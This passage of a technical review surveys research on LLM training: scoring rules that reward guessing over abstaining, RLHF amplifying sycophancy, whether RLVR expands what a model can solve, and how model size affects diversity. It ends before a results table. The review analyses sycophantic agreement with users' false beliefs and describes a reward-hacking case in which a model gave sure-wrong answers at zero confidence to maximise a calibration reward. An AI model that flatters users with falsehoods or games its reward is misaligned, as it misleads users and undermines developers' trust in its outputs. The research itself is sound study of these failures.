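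However, a model that declines to answer can leave out valid answers. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. The bound also gives little information about how serious an error is, because a biography with one wrong date counts as an error just like one that is wrong throughout.

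### Why guessing pays

Suppose A, B and C are competing answers to a factual question, only one is right, and the model's chances of being right with each are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, then answering A scores 0.6 on average. Even C scores 0.1 on average, so any of these guesses scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

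A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ and "I don't know" still scores 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right is worth

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2 in one place.) Answering A at 60% confidence is then worth $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$, so the model should say that it doesn't know.

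| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues direct this argument mainly at benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Nine of the ten they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models, so the incentive to guess reaches the model indirectly, even though a benchmark is not a training objective. In RLVR, the incentive is direct whenever the checking program gives zero to both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance.

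If an objective gives wrong answers a penalty of 3, the model that scores best on it will sometimes answer "I don't know". That objective is just as fixed as one without a penalty, so the incentive to guess comes from the scores, which developers can change.

### Telling a model the penalty

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the load limit of a lift. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the scoring rule in the prompt. The paper tests this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but still answered too many. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have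 done better by declining every question.

The researchers also had the model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. When the prompt did not mention scoring, this precaution reduced Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1 for errors, it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52.

Smaller models respond much less to the stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, taken from different stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined to answer 20% of questions on average. The rate rose to 91% when the prompt added "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." With this line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold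 made the models decline slightly less often.

These models thus readily say "I don't know" when asked to, but the answer is not reliable. A model that declines nine questions in ten at every threshold is not weighing its chance of being right against the stated stakes. Moon also showed the models one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Poor knowledge of their own accuracy cannot fully explain this result, because the prompt supplied the probability, although some models gave considerable weight to their own estimate instead.

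### Training with penalties

Training on the penalty should help in theory, but the results so far are mixed. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning with rewards of $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for "IDK". These are the same incentives on a different scale. They found no consistent gain across twelve training runs in four variants. Each run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence about what a large developer could achieve.

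Terven and colleagues got better results by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a copy to judge whether the original's answers were correct. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, this system answered 31% of questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, compared with 20% and 23% for a simpler confidence filter. On another question set, it still scored worse than it would have by declining every question. Moon found a similar weakness in a confidence filter, which worked on questions like those used to calibrate it but could score below zero on others.

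Moon also fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on examples that gave an answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold. After training with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds mostly corrected this. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, when without it they declined nearly all of them. The models had learned to decline in a particular format, much as the models trained towards one side of a disagreement lost their steerability mainly in one format.

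Some of the difficulty comes from using one model for every confidence threshold. *TruthRL* trains with a single penalty, and *Reinforced Hesitation* trains a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty produces only one balance between answering and declining.

Another option is to have the model state its confidence and let the user decide. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward for this by averaging the penalty over all thresholds. If $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, one version of the reward is

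$$v-(c-v)^2$$

A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it reports 60% confidence and 0.20 if it reports 100%. Finding better answers also increases its reward.

The first term is essential. Without it, a model can get the highest possible reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a comparison in which this seems to have happened. When the reward was the squared error alone, accuracy fell from 31% to below 1%, although the stated confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. With the combined reward, which was an equally fixed objective, accuracy rose from 31% to 66%.

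### How raters' liking for agreement becomes a reward

If a user writes, "I think the answer is A, but I'm really not sure," and A is wrong, a sycophantic model agrees anyway. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this behaviour from the raters' choices through the reward to the trained model.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues that found raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, but they have not tested this.

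The reward model can learn to prefer agreement in general only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when the average of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ over such pairs is positive, where $p$ is the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer. A majority for the agreeing answer in most pairs is not enough. If 55% of raters prefer it in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, the average is −0.11, so correcting answers get the higher average reward. The reward model can also learn to favour agreement without favouring either side of a public debate, because the raters may side with whichever view the user expressed.

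### When training amplifies agreement

To find out what optimisation does with such a reward, take the base model's agreeing answers and average $e^{R/\beta}$ over them, weighting each by its probability. Call this $m_1$, and let $m_0$ be the same average for the correcting answers. (β is again the weight of the KL penalty; the paper's β is its inverse.) Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. One can write their result as

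$$\frac{P^*(\text{agree})}{P^*(\text{correct})}=\frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{correct})}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $P$ is the base model's probability and $P^*$ the optimum's. Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer agreement, whichever two answers they compare. At a β of 1, agreement rises only to 34%, but at a β of 0.1 it reaches 76%. The amplification is the same one that turns small majorities into large ones, but here the minority has the facts on its side.

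Shapira and colleagues write that the effect practically disappears when the base model is confident in its own knowledge, but this holds only if the KL penalty is strong enough. With the same raters, a model that initially agrees 1% of the time will agree 7% of the time when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, and nearly always when β is 0.01.

A few highly rated answers can also reverse the direction in which training shifts the model. Suppose correcting answers all have a reward of 0.2, while 95% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 5%, perhaps especially charming ones, have a reward of 1. Correcting answers then have the higher average reward, 0.2 compared with 0.05, and at a β of 1 agreement falls from 30% to 28%. At a β of 0.1, agreement rises to 98%, because the optimum gives nearly all the probability to the charming answers. A developer who compared only average rewards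 would have expected agreement to fall.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each question with a false suggestion from the user, they had a model write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting them, and scored the answers with public reward models. Correcting answers had the higher average reward on most questions, but agreeing answers did on about 30–40%.

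They also sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the chosen one more likely to agree with the mistake on questions where the average reward had favoured agreement, and more likely to correct it on the others. The model was more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before. These results fit the theory, but the 128 scored answers came from a model that was told to agree or correct, and ordinary answers may get different rewards.

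Evidence from deployed assistants is consistent with this account but does not isolate the cause. Müller and colleagues note that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they studied. Shapira and colleagues mention a 2025 report in which OpenAI attributed a decline in a model's behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

### Correcting the reward

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose keeps the objective and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

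$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example where 55% of raters prefer agreement, this is 0.2, which equals the reward gap, and agreement stays at 30%. In the example with charming answers, it is 0.5 at a β of 0.1. The resulting optimum is closer to the ordinary one than any other distribution that does not increase agreement, so it keeps as much as possible of what the raters taught the model.

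The paper does not test this penalty in training. It cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy by using the adjusted reward to choose the best of several answers. The formula only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a base model that already agrees with 30% of false beliefs will continue to do so. A larger penalty could lower that rate.

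The penalty also requires a program that recognises agreement. People often express agreement only through what they emphasise or omit, so the program may make mistakes that the model learns to exploit. Developers must also know which of the users' beliefs are false, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. Where a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic, developers can reward correctness directly, and agreeing with the user gives no advantage if the check is properly designed.

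Sycophancy therefore results from using approval as a measure of truth, not from having a fixed objective. Some reliance on approval is hard to avoid on questions whose answers can't be checked independently.

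## Whether reinforcement learning adds answers the base model lacked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers, makes models much more accurate in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets models solve problems the base model could not solve, or only makes them more likely to give correct answers that the base model already gave occasionally.

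### The argument for a ceiling

In GRPO, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If one answer in sixteen is right, its advantage is 3.87 and each wrong answer's is −0.26. If all sixteen are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, prove that such a group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

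If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, a group contains both right and wrong answers with probability

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

If a model solves a problem one time in ten, a group of sixteen sampled answers has an 81% chance of including a correct one. That chance falls to 1.6% if the model solves the problem one time in a thousand, and to about one in 60,000 if it solves it one time in a million. Training cannot reinforce a correct answer that the model never samples, so the model learns almost nothing from the hardest problems.

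The claimed ceiling concerns training, which has to find correct answers in a practical number of samples, rather than the optimum of the objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as the KL penalty weakens towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to its correct answers. In the paper's example, a base model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong answers 0.25 each. The optimum approaches 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 for the correct answers, which keep their ratio because their rewards are equal, and zero for the wrong ones. Even if the correct answers had started with a combined probability of one in a million, that probability would approach 1. A perfect learner would therefore solve on the first attempt every problem that the base model has any chance of solving.

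Real training can also lose answers that the optimum would keep. Dymetman argues that a network that cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly will drift towards a few correct answers when the penalty is weak. In the same example, one candidate distribution is right 93% of the time and nearly keeps the base model's ratios, while another is right 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the probability. The second scores higher on the objective for any β below about 0.06, because the five extra points of accuracy outweigh the lost variety.

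The argument is weakest where it moves from a single problem to the whole model. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one changes its answers to others. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 30% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward. If training on shorter problems raised its accuracy on each step to 90%, it would solve the long one 35% of the time. Cai and colleagues' proof covers one problem at a time and does not rule this out, so only experiments can show how far skills carry over.

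### What pass@k can and cannot show

Most of these experiments report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The pass@1 score is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 estimates the share of problems a model can solve within 256 attempts.

The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time.

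| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 56% | practically 100% |
| After training | 45% | 51% | 61% |

The trained model is nine times as accurate on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base model solves more.

Since softmax gives every string some probability, pass@k would approach 100% for any model if $k$ were large enough, even for one that picked tokens at random. A model can also reach the right answer by luck. Many of these studies use problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right number for 23% of the problems within 256 attempts, and for 64% within 1,024. Luck matters much less in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

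Failure at large $k$ is also inconclusive, because a problem that a study calls unsolved may be one that the model solves rarely. Cai and colleagues calculate that if 256 independent samples contain no correct answer, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model's chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%. Several of the studies also use top-p sampling, which may have removed a rare token that the solution needed.

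### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence for a ceiling comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning without SFT first. The models included Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Most of the trained versions had learned with GRPO on school and competition problems, where only correct answers were rewarded. Base and trained models received the same prompts and sampling settings.

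The trained models did better at small $k$, but on every mathematics benchmark the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. Trained models chosen for their strong AIME results started with a lead of nearly 30%, but they also eventually fell behind. As training continued, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell.

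To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such problems, with at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model had also solved 25, with at least one sound solution for 23. On AIME 2024 they checked only a handful of problems, but most of the base model's solutions were also sound.

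Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and stays within its limits. They report that the base model assigns high probability to the trained models' solutions, and that six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, they report that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, can add reasoning patterns the base model lacked.

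The crossing curves are good evidence that training narrowed the range of problems these models could solve, but weaker evidence that it added nothing, because pass@k is an average over problems, and a model can gain some problems while losing more. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems. They found 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen2.5 mathematics model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. In 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. Its average accuracy on a single sample was 23.5%, so correct answers from the base model were not rare. This supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion for easy problems but is little evidence about hard ones.

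When a study counts only correct answers in the expected format, some of the measured gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Du and colleagues graded another small Qwen model both strictly, requiring the correct answer in the format that training had rewarded, and leniently, ignoring format. They then found the internal features that training had strengthened most, many of them related to step breaks and answer markers, and amplified them in the untrained model. Its strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%, but its lenient accuracy changed only modestly.

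Repeated sampling does not always recover answers that a model rarely gives. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) report that 512 samples from GPT-5.6 Sol included under 2% of the possible solutions to a set of Python problems.

### Borrowing a few tokens

If reinforcement learning only shifts probability among answers the base model already has, sampling differently from the base model might produce the same gains. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights by GRPO, without SFT, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then intervened in the original base model's writing and measured how much of that gain each intervention recovered.

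In the main method, the base model and the trained model receive the same text at every step. The program samples from the base model unless the two disagree on the most likely next token, in which case it inserts the trained model's most likely token. They disagreed at about 4% of positions.

| Intervention on the base model | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Force "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | below zero |
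| Force "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% | 35% |
| Force "Alright", then use the base model's own likeliest token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's likeliest token at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |

The figure for the opening word is rough. The trained model usually begins "Alright, I have this problem", yet forcing "Alright, I" gave an accuracy of only 11.6%, recovering 17% of the gain. The base model's accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. The 90.5% is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 77% to 109%, but similar replacements recovered 87% to 100% of the gain for three pairs of models on MATH-500, an easier set of 500 competition problems.

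Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the gain by sharpening the base model's distribution. Their method, power sampling, aims to raise the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and then rescale. In the running example, the probabilities of A, B and C would go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.94, 0.06 and 0.001. Power sampling gave no consistent improvement on AIME and recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500. The AIME result is not decisive, because the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the length limit or the approximate sampling procedure may have hidden some of the benefit. Still, the results suggest that reinforcement learning did more than make the base model's most likely answers even more likely.

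The replacements show that the base model had much of the necessary knowledge but made poor choices at particular points, since it wrote 96% of the tokens and could continue correctly after each insertion. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, but inserting the word by rule more than halved the base model's accuracy. Pausing to check the work helps after a mistake but otherwise interrupts the reasoning.

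Many selections among tokens the base model could already write can together amount to a new ability. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 replacements per response. Most of the replacements Zhang and colleagues examined changed ordinary words, often only the phrasing, so perhaps few mattered. Suppose that ten did, and that the base model would make each choice correctly half the time. It would make all ten correctly once in 1,024 attempts on average, so 256 attempts would usually all fail. A model that had learned to make those choices would solve the problem routinely, even though the base model could have written every token of the solution.

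With more attempts, the base model again caught up with the trained one, but the combination of the two went further:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Token-by-token combination | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

These figures come from a separate run, so the accuracies differ slightly from those above. At 256 attempts, the combination's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model was not (the confidence interval ran from −0.3 to 10.7 points). Choosing one model or the other for each whole answer gave only 61.45%, so the improvement depended on combining them within an answer. The combination also runs two models at every step, so each attempt takes more computation.

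The base and trained models tied at 256 attempts because the trained model had learned useful choices but its answers had become less varied, and the two effects cancelled out. The tie therefore understates what training added. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that reinforcement learning creates reasoning unavailable to the base model.

### Solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues accept the ceiling argument and try to get past the ceiling with a curriculum. Before each round, they have the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times to find the ones it rarely or never solves. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and they train the model on those solutions with SFT. They then train it with GRPO on a range of problems chosen for their difficulty. They run three rounds with each of five models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

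After curriculum training, average pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 was 9.8 points higher than before. After ordinary RLVR it was 0.5 points lower, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. Counted over all five models, the starting models failed on 538 problems in 256 attempts, and the curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these.

Chance could account for some of the 226. A problem that a model solves on average once in 500 attempts has a 40% chance of being solved at least once in a new set of 256. But chance would also make some solved problems appear unsolved, and the paper's totals imply that this happened with only 38, so most of the change must have another cause.

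Reinforcement learning may not be the cause. The study gave all versions of a model the same number of attempts, but only the curriculum-trained models learned from the teacher's solutions. It also didn't compare them with models trained on those solutions by SFT alone. Yue and colleagues found that a teacher's solutions can increase the range of problems a model can solve, so the two studies are compatible.

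Cai and colleagues' starting scores may also understate what their model could do. They report that Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems on the first attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured about 20% on each year's problems for a Qwen3 base model of the same size. The two groups may have used different versions, but a gap this large suggests that the prompt, the length limit or the grading lowered Qwen3-8B's starting score. Training may then have raised pass@256 partly by removing that obstacle. Ordinary RLVR, without any teacher, raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12% to 37%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

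In this study, "new" means that the starting model did not solve the problem in 256 attempts. Some of the 226 problems may have been impossible for that model and others only difficult, but the data cannot show which.

### Training for longer, or from an earlier start

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. If they are right, studies of short runs could miss the effect. The experiment by Du and colleagues gives this some support. They continued training for another 2,000 steps after their model seemed to have stopped improving, and its lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Formatting had changed much earlier, with about 86% of the strengthening of internal features complete after 50 steps. Because the lenient grade ignored format, the later gain looks like better reasoning, but the base model might have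 solved the same problems if given many attempts. In *ProRL* too, a solution "beyond" the base model can only mean one that the base model did not produce in the samples the researchers drew.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point of reinforcement learning rather than its duration. They trained a model with 1 billion weights from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. Starting from the same copy and using the same questions, they tried reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

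Reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When SFT came first, pass@32 rose during SFT and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the preceding SFT rather than to reinforcement learning itself. They suggest that a model that has already seen solutions to the same questions refines those solutions instead of discovering others.

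This comparison holds the starting model and the questions fixed, so it is good evidence that the order of training matters. But it stops at 32 attempts. Zhang and colleagues' trained model was more than eight points ahead of its base model at 16 and 64 attempts, and lost its lead only at 256. Bansal and colleagues would have classified that model as having expanded too if they had tested it at 32 attempts. Their own models might also lose their lead with more attempts.

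The base model determined how much reinforcement learning could achieve. Reinforcement learning alone was less effective on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, than on GSM8K. Using a model with 4 billion weights did not increase the gain, but adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining did. Supervised fine-tuning with about 23 different solutions per question gave a higher pass@32 than reinforcement learning, which suggests that varied examples can supply approaches that a model's own attempts miss. Some runs from the earliest copies failed to improve, and the main results leave those runs out.

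The correct answers here were rare at the start. The model learned from its own attempts and never saw a worked solution during reinforcement learning, so some of its early attempts must have been right for training to begin.

### Combining known skills

A model that learns to combine steps it can already do separately could produce solutions it had practically no chance of giving before. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this with Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 36 from 3, 5 and 7 with (5 + 7) × 3. After reinforcement learning alone, models solved problems with more numbers than their training problems had, and they used arrangements of operations that were absent from those problems, though the base model may have met similar expressions in its pretraining text. The models learned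 balanced calculations earlier than long, lopsided ones, and they remained weak on expressions with most of the operations on the right-hand side.

*Composition-RL* (2026) also reports that models can solve longer chains of problems than they were trained on. The researchers trained models on pairs of problems, joined so that the answer to the first became part of the second, and then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights averaged 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original single problems. Models with 8, 14 and 30 billion weights also improved. But a model that solves 40% of the chains without training on pairs can already combine steps, so the training made it more reliable at something it could already do.

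Training on separate skills has been less successful. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised two mathematical skills but never saw a problem that needed both. They often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill, but almost always failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most settings where a problem required a different strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that practising skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills.

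*Select and Improve* (2026) tests more directly what a model must learn before reinforcement learning can help. Its tasks are chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with a limited number of elements. All the models learned the single calculations through SFT, and some were also trained on chains of two. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five then greatly improved the models that had trained on chains of two, but did not improve the others at all.

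The exploration argument predicts this. A model that sometimes links two calculations will occasionally complete a chain of three and receive a reward, while one that never links them gets no reward to learn from. This also limits how far the hopeful example of the ten-step problem applies, because better single steps help only if the model tries to combine them.

### Where the results really conflict

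Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the number of attempts. A trained model can be well ahead of its base model at 32 or 64 attempts but level with it or behind at 256. The difficulty of the problems also matters, because the base model soon finds nearly all the answers to easy problems, which leaves little for training to add over many attempts. Cai and colleagues' results differ from those for ordinary RLVR largely because their models saw outside solutions.

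Bansal and colleagues attribute narrowing to earlier SFT, but Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found base models catching up even where reinforcement learning had started directly from the base model. Earlier exposure to worked reasoning might explain this. Zhang and colleagues cite work that describes "Alright" as an opening from Qwen3's own training data, so a Qwen base model may have learned from such reasoning before any separate SFT stage. Researchers could test this by sampling Bansal and colleagues' models, whose training text is known exactly, 256 times or more.

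The other disagreement is about combining skills. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, and *Select and Improve* describes its own results as in tension with theirs. The models may have differed in how often they combined skills before training, even by accident. That alone could determine whether reinforcement learning had anything to reward, but neither result shows how low the starting rate can be before reinforcement learning fails.

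These experiments show reinforcement learning making rare answers common, which matters most to users who ask only once. They don't show it producing a correct answer that the base model had zero probability of giving, and no finite number of samples could show that. Training can also make an unusual but correct method rarer while average accuracy rises. To find out what the model has lost, developers need to test it on the same problems before and after training, with many attempts at each.

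## Whether larger models escape the limits

A larger model usually learns its training text better, so it should make fewer mistakes caused by poor learning. It should also fit its training objective more closely, including the parts that make some answers rare.

### What to expect of a better learner

In next-token prediction, a larger model can reduce the loss above the text's entropy, but not the entropy itself. In theory, the errors small models make should therefore become rarer as models grow, but answers that are uncommon in the text may improve late because getting them wrong adds little to the loss.

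Larger models should still have any limits that are present at the training objective's optimum. Even a perfect predictor would repeat a popular mistake as often as the texts contain it, and would lack information about circumstances that the texts leave out. The optimum for post-training often has less varied answers than the base model, so a larger model that gets closer to it should give less varied answers. Suppose that a base model gives answer C 10% of the time, and that the examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) contain it 1.5% of the time. A small model that moves halfway from the base rate to the examples' rate gives C about 6% of the time, while a larger one that moves nine-tenths of the way gives it about 2.4% of the time.

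The same reasoning is more encouraging for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model at the optimum solves every problem that the base model has any chance of solving, and a stronger base model produces more correct answers to reinforce.

This reasoning assumes that only the model's size changes, but companies often also change the data and post-training when they build a larger model. The reasoning also doesn't cover unusual prompts, for which the optimum of the training objective may not determine an answer.

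### Variety in base models

A base model becomes more varied as it nears the optimum only if it started out less varied than its training text. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) tested whether three model families with public training text were less varied than that text. They gave each model the first three to five tokens of 20,000 short passages and compared its next two to four tokens with those in the original text.

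Nearly every opening has only one recorded continuation, so the researchers could not measure variety separately for each one. Instead, they measured the entropy of the openings and continuations together and subtracted the entropy of the openings alone:

$$H(Y\mid X)=H(X,Y)-H(X)$$

They calculated both terms from the similarities between texts, as in the Vendi score, and converted the result into an effective number of different continuations:

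| Family | Training text | Sampling from the full distribution | Always the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 179 |

With the full distribution, a perfect predictor would match the first column. These models fell short of it by 8% to 12%, and the gap also appeared in models with about 7 billion weights. Wu and Farnia prove that their measure is concave, which implies that a finite sample has, on average, less entropy than the population it comes from. A model that copies such a sample too closely will also have too little entropy, so training on more text should narrow the gap.

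Part of the gap may come from the test. If an opening came from the middle of a document, the model was given it as the start of one, without the earlier text that shaped the original continuation. The continuations were also only a few words long, so the result is weak evidence about whether the models lacked ideas.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models of different sizes, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model then described each story with one word for each of eight attributes, such as location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers averaged the entropy of these labels across the attributes. If every story were set in a forest, for example, the entropy for location would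 be zero.

In both families, larger base models wrote more varied stories. This fits the first half of the prediction, although the researchers did not compare the stories with the frequencies in the training text. Some of the variety in base models' stories comes from poor or off-topic writing.

### Variety after post-training

When Springer and colleagues tested the official instruction-tuned version of each model, the trend reversed, and larger models wrote less varied stories. Both versions of each model had the same network design and pretraining data, so the reversal must have come from post-training.

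Asking for several stories in one conversation increased variety, but not to the base model's level. Larger models still produced less variety under every prompting method, except that variety stayed roughly constant across Llama sizes when the prompt asked for several stories. These results are compatible with the larger gains that Verbalized Sampling had produced in larger models. A larger model can gain more from such a prompt because its default answers are less varied, and still not reach the variety of its base model.

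Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned models themselves, varying the training settings, the duration and the number of examples. Models that more closely fitted new text from the same source as the SFT examples wrote less varied stories. Adding examples reduced variety further. These results support the idea that larger models lose more variety because they learn narrow data better. They are stronger evidence than the results from the official models, whose post-training may have differed by size.

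Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) had already reported the decline with size in *NoveltyBench*. They gave 20 post-trained models 1,100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", and sampled ten answers to each at temperature 1. A classifier grouped the answers, counting two as different if someone who had read one would benefit from reading the other. It matched human judgements on 79% of the test pairs.

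The number of different answers does not show whether they are any good, so the researchers also calculated a usefulness score. They imagined a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability 0.8. An answer earns its quality rating $u_i$, from 1 to 10, only if it differs from all the earlier ones:

$$\text{usefulness}=\frac{1-0.8}{1-0.8^{10}}\sum_{i=1}^{10}0.8^{\,i-1}\,n_i u_i$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 for a new kind of answer and 0 for a repeat. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score only 2.2, while one that gave ten different answers of quality 3 would score 3. The results for the two families with published sizes were:

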